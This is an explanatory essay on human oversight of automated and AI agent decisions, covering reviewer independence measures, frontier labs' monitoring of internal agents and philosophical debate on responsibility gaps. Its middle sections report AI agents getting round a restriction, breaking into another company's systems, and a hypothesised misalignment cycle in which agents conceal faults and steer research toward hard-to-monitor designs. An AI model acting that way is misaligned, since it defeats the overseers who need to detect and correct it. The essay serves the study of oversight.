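The main objection to the measure is that random disagreement raises the score. Suppose two loan officers each depart from 5 per cent of the recommendations. One does so when she finds a mistake in the file, and the other overrules every twentieth recommendation to look independent. Both score 0.29. An officer who ignored the files and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum. This is consistent with Douer and Meyer's aim of measuring a person's causal contribution, whether or not it improves the decision, but it makes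 the score dangerous as a target for staff.

The opposite error is also possible. An officer might study each file before she looks at the recommendation, and agree with it 95 per cent of the time because she and the system are both usually right. She would also score 0.29, even though she decided every case herself, because the formula measures only the part of her decisions that the recommendation does not predict.

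It also needs recommendations that vary. A coding agent's permission requests all amount to "let me do this". If Y records only that, an observer learns nothing from it, and a user who approves 93 per cent of requests scores 1. If she approves all of them, both entropies are zero and the score is undefined. The full version of the model avoids some of these problems by including the information and analysis behind each recommendation, but few organisations will have enough data to estimate so many probabilities.

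Finally, the score is an average over many cases, so it cannot show who caused a particular harm. It also assumes that conditions stay the same. If an officer checks files carefully in January and hardly at all by June, a single score for the half-year will not show the change. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score repeatedly.

### What a person needs in order to decide

Howarth's conditions for real oversight can be reduced to four: information, competence, time and the power to refuse. They are easiest to see in the case of the travel company's supervisor, who must approve a €600 charge.

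She needs some information that does not come from the agent. If she sees only its summary, "customer requested Sunday flight", she cannot discover the price limit in the customer's original message. She needs enough competence to know that a €200 change fee is unusual on that route, and enough time to look it up. She also needs the power to refuse without harming herself. If the company measures her by the number of bookings she completes, each refusal counts against her, even if the manual gives her the authority to refuse.

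Douer and Meyer describe the lack of this last condition as a double bind, in which someone has the duty to prevent a result but not the authority to do so. That person may also take the blame for the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly argued in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* that adding a person to an automated process is a safeguard only if that person has the means and the authority to intervene effectively.

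The four conditions are necessary, but Anthropic's trial suggests they are not enough. The analysts had the data, were specialists, spent about an hour on the task and were free to reject anything the agent proposed, yet they followed it in 86 per cent of their choices. According to Obozrevatel, the researchers think that experts often start without a settled view and form one as they work. If the agent argues for one option while they do, they may adopt its assumptions without giving the alternative much thought. A real decision therefore also seems to require serious consideration of the alternative, and giving the reviewer more time does not guarantee that.

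### Do the remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to record how often reviewers overrule the system and how long they take. A very short response time can prove that no review happened, since nobody reads a ten-page contract in four seconds, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer was doing something else. Override rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate may mean that the reviewer is careless or that the system is good. Sudden changes in the rate are more useful. If one officer's rate falls from 8 per cent to 1 per cent while her colleagues' rates stay the same, her manager should find out why. A minimum override rate would be a mistake, since staff could meet it by overruling the system at random.

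A company can get more direct evidence by planting known errors among real requests. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this for the decisions that AI companies reserve for people, and it has precedents outside AI. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of airport staff, and American clinical laboratories must process test samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside samples from real patients.

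The organisation needs a fair number of planted errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 12 out of 20, her estimated rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie between 36 and 81 per cent. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and someone has to make sure that any the reviewers miss never take effect.

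Planting errors would not have revealed the influence on Anthropic's analysts, because neither option was wrong. Where two options are equally acceptable, an organisation could randomly vary which one its system recommends, as the trial did. It would have to tell staff in general terms that it does this, or risk losing their trust when they find out. It should not randomise recommendations on benefits claims, where they may affect whether someone can pay the rent.

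Requiring written reasons is a traditional way to make officials think, and Ghanem's point that people choose more carefully when they expect to justify themselves supports it. But the analysts' written explanations were full of the agent's arguments, and few acknowledged it. A court or an auditor who read only the explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the reasoning wasn't the analyst's own. The requirement would probably work better if reviewers had to include something the agent had not supplied, such as the strongest case for the other option or a fact they had checked in the original documents. Reviewers could ask an AI system to write either one, but an auditor could at least verify the fact.

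The fourth remedy is to have people decide before they see the recommendation. The experimental support for it predates AI agents. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made users stop and think, including one in which they had to decide first. These designs reduced the 199 participants' overreliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

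Anthropic's trial is less encouraging, since 60 per cent of the analysts who had stated a preference abandoned it when the agent disagreed. Stating a preference may still have made analysts slightly less likely to side with the agent. The agent's position was random, so it should have opposed about half of the stated preferences. Analysts who stated one would then have ended up on the agent's side in roughly (60 + 94) / 2 = 77 per cent of cases, below the overall rate of 86 per cent. But the researchers did not assign analysts to state a preference, and those who did may have been more confident to begin with.

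Deciding first also means doing the whole job by hand, which removes most of the reason for having the system. An organisation can limit this extra work by hiding the recommendation for only a random sample of cases. Suppose the bank does this for one loan application in ten. If an officer agrees with the system in 80 per cent of cases when the recommendation is hidden and 97 per cent when she sees it, seeing it changes her decision in at least 17 per cent of cases. The bank can then check whether the changes are improvements by comparing her decisions in both groups with a careful second review. Judging some applications without help also keeps her in practice.

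## What is left for people when AI agents also do the reviewing?

The bank could hide the system's recommendation from its loan officer because she still saw every application. At the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, agents produce far more work than the staff can read, and other AI systems check most of it. Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published figures on how much of the checking people still do.

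Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies how AI models might escape human control, collected many of these figures in their November 2026 report. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research and development to agents, and consider it complete once no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work. Apollo has an interest in the subject, since it also tests both companies' monitoring software.

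### Execution, review and decision-making

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delegated work into execution, review and decision-making. Execution includes writing code and preparing training data. Review means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making consists of setting direction and authorising. Setting direction means choosing the questions to investigate and the experiments to run. Authorising means approving steps where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model.

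They think the companies have almost finished handing over execution. At Anthropic, agents do at least large chunks of the task in more than 90 per cent of research and development work. In 26 per cent they "lead". Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* explains that this means taking a task from a general request to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. The handover appears slower at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

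Decision-making has shifted to AI agents the least. Senior staff still approve releases, and people set the broad research directions. In one Anthropic project, though, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful thing a person did was set the direction.

Keeping the power to authorise work does not make up for losing the power to set its direction. Suppose agents choose a company's experiments and the chief scientist approves each large one. She can refuse a bad experiment, but she can't approve a useful one that no agent proposed. Apollo worries that an agent could steer research towards model designs that are hard to monitor. An agent could do this even if each experiment along the way deserved her approval.

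### Fifty transcripts a week

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. One monitor screens every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second monitor later examines transcripts, the records of what agents did. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that about 50 of the most urgent go to people.

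Apollo used these numbers to estimate what share of the agents' activity people see. Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts, but Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flag rate as one to two per 1,000. The total per week is therefore between

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million.

People review 50 of them, so their share is between

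50 / 100 million = 0.00005 per cent and 50 / 50 million = 0.0001 per cent.

People see at most about one transcript in a million. This estimate is useful mainly as an order of magnitude, because its inputs are rounded and cover a single platform, and transcripts vary in length.

The estimate also covers only dedicated safety review, so it doesn't mean that the other 99.9999 per cent goes unseen. An engineer who reads her agent's code before adding it to the company's software is also reviewing the agent's work. Anthropic's staff do so much of this that human code review has become the main constraint on the company's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

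On the other hand, the true share could be even smaller if the total leaves out transcripts that no monitor examined. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a company document, one after-the-fact monitor sampled 25 per cent of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic involving tools. These rates may be out of date, because Anthropic announced at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

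Fifty reviews a week can be valuable or nearly worthless, depending on how well software picks the cases. Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts show an agent doing serious damage. If the 50 were chosen at random, people would see one of these about once every four years. If the software ranked the flags perfectly, they would see all 10 every week. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the automated summaries its reviewers rely on, or the human review itself.

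Apollo infers that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents went on to further review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the two companies count different things, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's staff are more watchful.

### From a flag to a stop

A review also has to come in time. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had got round a restriction. The company's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that.

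Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after a person was looking at the problem, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's public documents that reviewers should either dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Stopping this run took five times that long. The reviewer may have needed the time to understand what had happened, or she may have lacked the authority to stop an expensive run. Better tools would help her understand the problem faster, but if she lacked the authority, she would have to be given it.

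Anthropic's figure of a billion decisions in August, spread over 30,000 agents, works out to about 45 decisions an hour for each agent. At roughly that rate, an agent would make more than 100 further decisions in the 2.5 hours before anyone stopped it.

Some delays are much longer. Anthropic says people almost always review an escalated transcript within a week. But the earliest of several incidents in Anthropic's tests, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic started reviewing the transcripts of those tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

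Apollo also worries about a sudden surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks, though staff would presumably work faster in an emergency. However, Anthropic already gets 100,000 flags a week without such a queue, because software handles nearly all of them. A surge could therefore leave the delay unchanged but increase the number of flags that no person sees, so Apollo wants companies to report separately how many flags AI systems resolve by themselves.

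Outsiders also cannot tell who may order a stop. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI studied the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). One named role can approve a model's temporary use before an audit is complete, but the documents name nobody who can withdraw that approval. Someone inside each company may well have these powers. An outsider could still hold the company as a whole to account, but a reviewer with an urgent flag needs to know which person to contact.

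### Why people hold up the work

Agents work quickly and then wait for someone to answer them. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. In a 100-minute session, that means 80 minutes of waiting and 20 of work. Making the agent twice as fast would save only 10 minutes, whereas halving the wait would save 40. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

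Removing people also gives a larger speedup when they have less left to do. Cutting the wait from 80 minutes to 60 shortens the session from 100 minutes to 80, making it 1.25 times as fast. Cutting the last 20 minutes of waiting shortens it from 40 minutes to 20, making it twice as fast. A company that has automated nearly everything therefore has the strongest incentive to automate the last human check, particularly if it fears a competitor will do so first.

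The 80 per cent figure probably makes waiting look more wasteful than it is, since the user may be supervising other agents or doing something else useful in the meantime. Companies can also choose to accept the delay. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and reward. At the end of August, some were still waiting for a person to review them.

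### The arguments about automated review

The companies' best argument for automated review is volume. Anthropic would need about 16,000 full-time reviewers to check a billion decisions a month at ten seconds each. Its monitor usually screens an action within seconds, before the agent carries it out. The company also says its monitoring can detect behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which a person reading one transcript at a time could easily miss.

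People do not handle large numbers of alerts well either. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares the problem with cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

Apollo's main objection is that the monitors may share the agents' blind spots. The monitors that rud.is lists for Anthropic are versions of Claude, and so are many of the agents they watch. If they do share blind spots, adding another monitor based on a similar model would give less protection than it seems to, by Ghanem's reasoning about independent checks.

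Pistillo and colleagues also fear what they call a misalignment cycle. An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such an agent helped to train and test its successor, it could pass the fault on and conceal it, and a more capable successor could do the same. They present this as a possible path to losing control and do not claim it has happened. People would find it hard to notice, because they would be relying on tests the faulty agents had helped run.

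Human review can deteriorate in less dramatic ways. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that an agent submits its code with its own account of what it did and why, and that reviewers tend to accept this account. Over months, reviewers also come to judge what is normal by the code and tests that agents have written. When a company introduces a new model, its monitors keep using the old model's behaviour as their baseline until someone updates them.

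The companies accept some of this. OpenAI cautions that the software it uses to block risky actions "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Stricter blocking would slow the agents down. Real-time checks on a model's output can also add more than 20 per cent to the cost of running the model, according to an Anthropic finding cited by Srikumar and Nguyen.

Independent investigators also have too much material to review by hand. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, evaluators used other agents to search the records for harmful actions. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the evaluators acknowledged the limits and biases of this method.

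People therefore can't realistically replace AI agents in screening individual actions. Volume is a much weaker reason to have AI agents authorise a large training run or a release, because a company presumably makes few such decisions. A day's delay also matters less when the preparation has taken weeks.

### Reserved decisions and planted flaws

Apollo wants each company to disclose its non-delegable decisions, those it reserves for people however capable its agents become. Apollo's candidates include approving large training runs, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic said in a November 2026 stock market filing that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but did not say which.

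Apollo also suggests reserving for people the decision to shut down agents or training runs. That could make the delay in the OpenAI incident harder to shorten, because a monitor would have to wait for a person even when it had good grounds to stop the agent. It would be safer to let either software or a person stop a run, but let only a person restart it. A company can usually resume a stopped run, but it may not be able to undo what an agent did during the wait. An agent that protects other systems would need different treatment, since stopping it could do harm.

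A list of decisions reserved for people doesn't show that people make them independently. In Anthropic's own trial, analysts mostly chose what their agents favoured. Apollo therefore wants companies to report how often people override flawed proposals planted as a test. Major decisions are too rare for this test to give a precise result. If executives rejected all five flawed proposals planted in a year, their true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 48 per cent, and planting many more would make the test obvious.

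The same method suits everyday review better. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws in its agents' work. The monitors flag 180, the software that ranks the flags passes 90 to people, and people recognise 60. The monitors detect 90 per cent of the flaws, but people recognise only 30 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting the share of flaws that neither monitors nor people identify. Taken literally, that share would be at most 10 per cent here, because the monitors flagged 180 of the 200. The company would need to publish the result at every stage to show how many flaws people never recognised.

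On setting direction, Apollo proposes reporting automation separately for each line of research, along with the computing power that agents may use without asking. Anthropic's overall figure of 26 per cent could mean that agents lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or that they lead every task in a quarter of the projects and none in the rest. Only in the second case would agents already be running whole lines of research, with people doing little more than supervising.

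Finally, companies would describe every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. These reports would cover only decisions on the company's list and only the cases it detected, so a company with poor monitoring could report the fewest cases.

### What the companies have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted parts of this programme voluntarily. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists the measures of oversight Anthropic has proposed: the share of agent activity it monitors, the time until review and how often flags are raised. These overlap with Apollo's measures of delay and coverage, but they don't show whether the human reviewers notice what is wrong. Anthropic also said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations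 and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected model behaviour in September 2026, starting with six incidents. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it will release reports even before it has fully fixed the problems they describe. In November it repeated its view that the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

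Apollo doubts that voluntary arrangements will be enough. The research organisation METR carried out what Apollo calls the most extensive independent assessment so far, at Anthropic. The public version omitted most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. Apollo wants a US government centre to set a common reporting standard and independent assessors to check what companies submit.

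Apollo has agreed to a pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine their training or weaken controls on later models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will choose which employees the researchers may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes with them. The public may therefore have to accept some findings without seeing all the evidence, from an organisation that needs OpenAI's cooperation to do the work.

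## Can a harm be left with nobody accountable, or with the wrong person?

If an agent at one of these companies damaged a customer's systems, an investigator would look for someone to blame. She might find an executive who set the direction of the work, an engineer who approved part of it and a reviewer who never saw the transcript. Perhaps none of them could have prevented the damage. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether there can be nobody to blame for a harm like this. Other writers worry that someone will take the blame for a system she hardly controlled.

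### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines, where whoever had control is to blame for a harm. The manual describes how a machine will behave, so the operator is responsible for what it does as long as it behaves that way. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down her house with a candle is to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded.

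Learning machines, he argues, break this arrangement:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives.
2. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so its maker cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Its operator cannot do so either if the machine is faster or better informed than she is, or acts where she cannot see it.
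4. Therefore some of the harms such machines cause will have nobody whom it is fair to blame.

One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn where to wait. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they should learn to wait there, then learn to stop when it ends. Suppose a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs her firm a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually settle into a good pattern. But they learn by trial and error, so they can't work without making some errors, and no engineer could have removed this one in advance.

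The second premise depends on how people build the machine. In a conventional program, someone wrote every line and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read as rules, so people have to infer its behaviour from tests, and the results go out of date if the network keeps learning. Most of today's language models, however, do not change these numbers during use, so a company can test the exact model it will deploy. But their behaviour also depends on the text they receive, including text from other agents, and nobody can test all of that.

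For the third premise, Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check each diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose. Matthias also assumes, without defending the assumption, that nobody can blame the machine itself.

He accepts that some accidents have always been nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. He claims that learning machines will make such cases far more common, and that people will not give the machines up.

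Matthias's argument is weakest on foresight. He considers a manufacturer who knows that 97 per cent of its lifts perform within 1 per cent of the optimum, and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but a company that installs 1,000 such lifts can expect about 30 to fall short. It can decide whether that risk is acceptable and what it will do for the people affected, even though it cannot predict which executive will miss her meeting. Matthias concedes something close to this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He calls that a different point, but his critics could reasonably treat it as the main one.

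### Many hands

The investigator may also fail to find a culprit because too many people were involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, listing many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the ease of blaming the computer, and companies that claim ownership of software but refuse liability for it.

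More information helps with the problem of many hands but does not close Matthias's gap. Suppose the investigator obtains every email, log and design document. If she can now tell who did what and who should have known better, the problem was many hands. She may still struggle to decide how much each contribution matters, but she has people to question. If she instead finds that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm, it is a case of Matthias's gap.

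The two problems often occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* suggests this when it observes that responsibility becomes harder to ascribe as systems become more complex. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, describe a boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose family may try a wristband that senses stress and prompts him to resist the urge to wash his hands. His therapists would depend on his parents, on technicians and on sensor data whose processing they barely understand. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises from the relations between actors, human or digital, and cannot be attributed to them separately.

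They are right that no single participant controls the treatment. But if the wristband misreads the boy's stress and he gets worse, his parents will need someone to question. In Bovens's terms, a network cannot be held accountable unless some person or organisation has to explain what it did. Kropp and Renner also say that responsibility is more fragmented in less coordinated networks. This suggests having the hospital agree in advance to answer for the whole treatment.

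### Sceptics of the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new kinds of machines.

Other sceptics argue that a person who chose to install the lifts or deploy the agent can answer for that choice, even if she could not predict what followed. Walton (2026) argues similarly in *The Decision No One Authored* that even a much more capable machine, one that could answer for its own acts, would not thereby answer for a person's decision to use it.

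This covers many cases, because companies often deploy systems with known faults or without adequate tests. It is less convincing when the choice was good. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system thoroughly and finds that it makes fewer mistakes than its doctors. Then the system misdiagnoses a patient in a way that no test had revealed. The hospital can answer for choosing the system, but it seems wrong to blame it for a choice that was better than the alternative.

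Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that responsibility does not always require blame. He considers a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. If the driver told her parents that the accident was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, most people would be appalled. The parents are entitled to an explanation from him, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

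Kiener argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He imagines a self-driving car whose software, designed by Carol, sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan each have to answer for the whole crash, and he rejects the idea that each person's share of responsibility shrinks as more people become responsible.

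Kiener's argument doesn't quite refute Matthias, because Matthias is concerned with blame as well as explanation. Carol and Dan may both owe the victims an explanation without either of them deserving blame. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think that much of this debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, especially about the importance of reactions such as resentment. Carol and Dan's case may leave a gap if responsibility means deserving resentment, but not if it means owing an explanation. Having many people to question may also be of little use to the victims if each person refers them to someone else.

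Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, which is a reason to leave some of them open. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has no good option, and letting a machine choose might be a mercy to her. But a minister who wants to cut benefits without taking the blame would also welcome having a machine make the decision.

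### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons proposed keeping people in control to prevent the gap. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks, but it still has no generally accepted definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply one. They began with a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, a person is responsible for an act if her way of deciding responds to reasons and is her own. A man whose phobia stops him from leaving the house to help someone, though he knows he should, fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second.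 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these requirements into two conditions, tracking and tracing, for people and machines acting together.

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond both to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be able to behave properly in circumstances other than those that occurred, so good results alone are not enough. In one example, a program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no mistakes, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals. Similarly, a weapon that has never hit a child meets the condition only if it would recognise a child and hold its fire when the commander has reason not to shoot.

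The agents would have bought the traveller's €460 flight even if she had been willing to pay no more than €300, because she never gave them a figure. They were therefore not tracking her reasons, but they were tracking the travel company's, since a price above €500 would have sent the charge to a supervisor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system must track, and allow designers and legislators to count as well as users. The traveller and the company could therefore accept their definition of meaningful human control and still disagree about whether the booking met it.

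The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car at the moment of the accident, but she is responsible because she chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who will have to rely on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check it beforehand, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible.

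It matters that the same person meets both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business. The commander accepts responsibility for using the weapon but, for lack of training, overestimates what it can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, so unlike Tigard, they think such gaps are real. Unlike Matthias, they think training and better institutions can prevent them.

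Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A commander might control a weapon by choosing carefully when and where to use it, and a city might keep automated cars under control by giving them lanes that pedestrians and cyclists cannot enter. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war still meets them and is fully to blame for the attack.

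The account is hard for a regulator to apply. It requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons often enough, but how often depends on the setting, and the two philosophers give no thresholds. They offer designers a good list of questions, but a company that wants to call its system controlled will usually find a reading of "relevant" that allows it.

### Control without judging the values

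Walton thinks a person can have meaningful control over a decision, and answer for it, without having judged the values behind it. He describes a recruiter whose software, trained on the firm's past hiring records, ranks applicants by how likely they are to become what the firm calls a "high performer". The recruiter can overrule any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who decided. But nobody at the firm considered what a good performer in this job would be.

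A defender of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that if the old records are biased, the software already fails their test because it doesn't track the relevant moral reasons. Walton accepts this but says the answer addresses whether the values are right, not whether anyone judged them. He imagines a support desk whose software predicts which requests will escalate, using a definition of escalation that nobody disputes. The values are fine, but the operator may follow the ranking without deciding how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it.

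Walton calls the missing step authorship. Someone must exercise judgement over the system's purpose, the standard its output must meet, how to verify the output, whether to act on it, and the final form of the result. Being able to explain the values if asked is not enough.

Walton's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and he runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. The argument rests on invented cases, so its value depends on whether they are convincing. The recruiter case is convincing because many firms buy software whose targets the vendor chose. The standard may ask too much, since nurses and judges apply rules they did not write and still answer for their decisions. Walton allows for this by accepting the judgment of someone earlier in the process, provided that she judged the values for this particular use. A manager at the firm could satisfy much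 of his requirement by deciding, before advertising the job, what the ranking should reward.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, applies a similar argument to governments. In his hypothetical city, one AI system coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets. It gradually moves investment to districts that already perform well, and sends more police to places with more recorded incidents, where the police record still more. The system is working as designed, but when residents complain, the elected officials cannot explain the trade-offs, which were settled when the city set up and authorised the system. Santoro wants governments to decide, before buying a system, what it may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act alone, and to make vendors prove that they have built in those limits.

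### Crumple zones and accountability sinks

Walton expects the recruiter's firm to blame her if it is sued, because she was the last person to handle the decision and is the easiest to replace. He is extending the idea of the moral crumple zone, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it, which protects the system and its maker. Elish's cases include the 2009 crash of an Air France flight, in which the autopilot switched off and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. Unlike these pilots, Walton's recruiter had plenty of control but failed to use her judgement.

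A procedure can also leave nobody to blame. In his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former investment bank analyst, coined the term "accountability sink" for a rulebook, computer system or set of best practices that separates the people who make decisions from the people affected by them. Suppose the traveller rings to complain about the €460, and the employee tells her the system sets the prices. The employee cannot change the price and has no way to pass the complaint on. The traveller cannot fairly be angry with the employee, and the managers who chose the pricing system never hear from her, so they have no reason to improve it.

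An accountability sink can exist without AI, or without any machine at all. Some are useful, because an official who cannot make exceptions cannot take bribes to make them. The harm comes when complaints don't reach anyone who can act on them.

| Problem | Who had control | Where the blame goes |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody had enough | Nowhere, if people are fair |
| Many hands | Many people, each in part | Nowhere, until someone works out the shares |
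| Moral crumple zone | Mostly other people | To the person nearest the failure |
| Accountability sink | Whoever chose the procedure | To the procedure, or to staff who cannot change it |

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, adopted its findings in November 2019.

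The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these labels several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it waited a second before acting because Uber's engineers had built in a delay to prevent needless emergency braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving the car.

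The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months earlier. Its cameras recorded operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests as factors.

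Several people therefore had control. The operator could have braked, the engineers chose the one-second delay, and the managers decided how many operators to use and how closely to supervise them. Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

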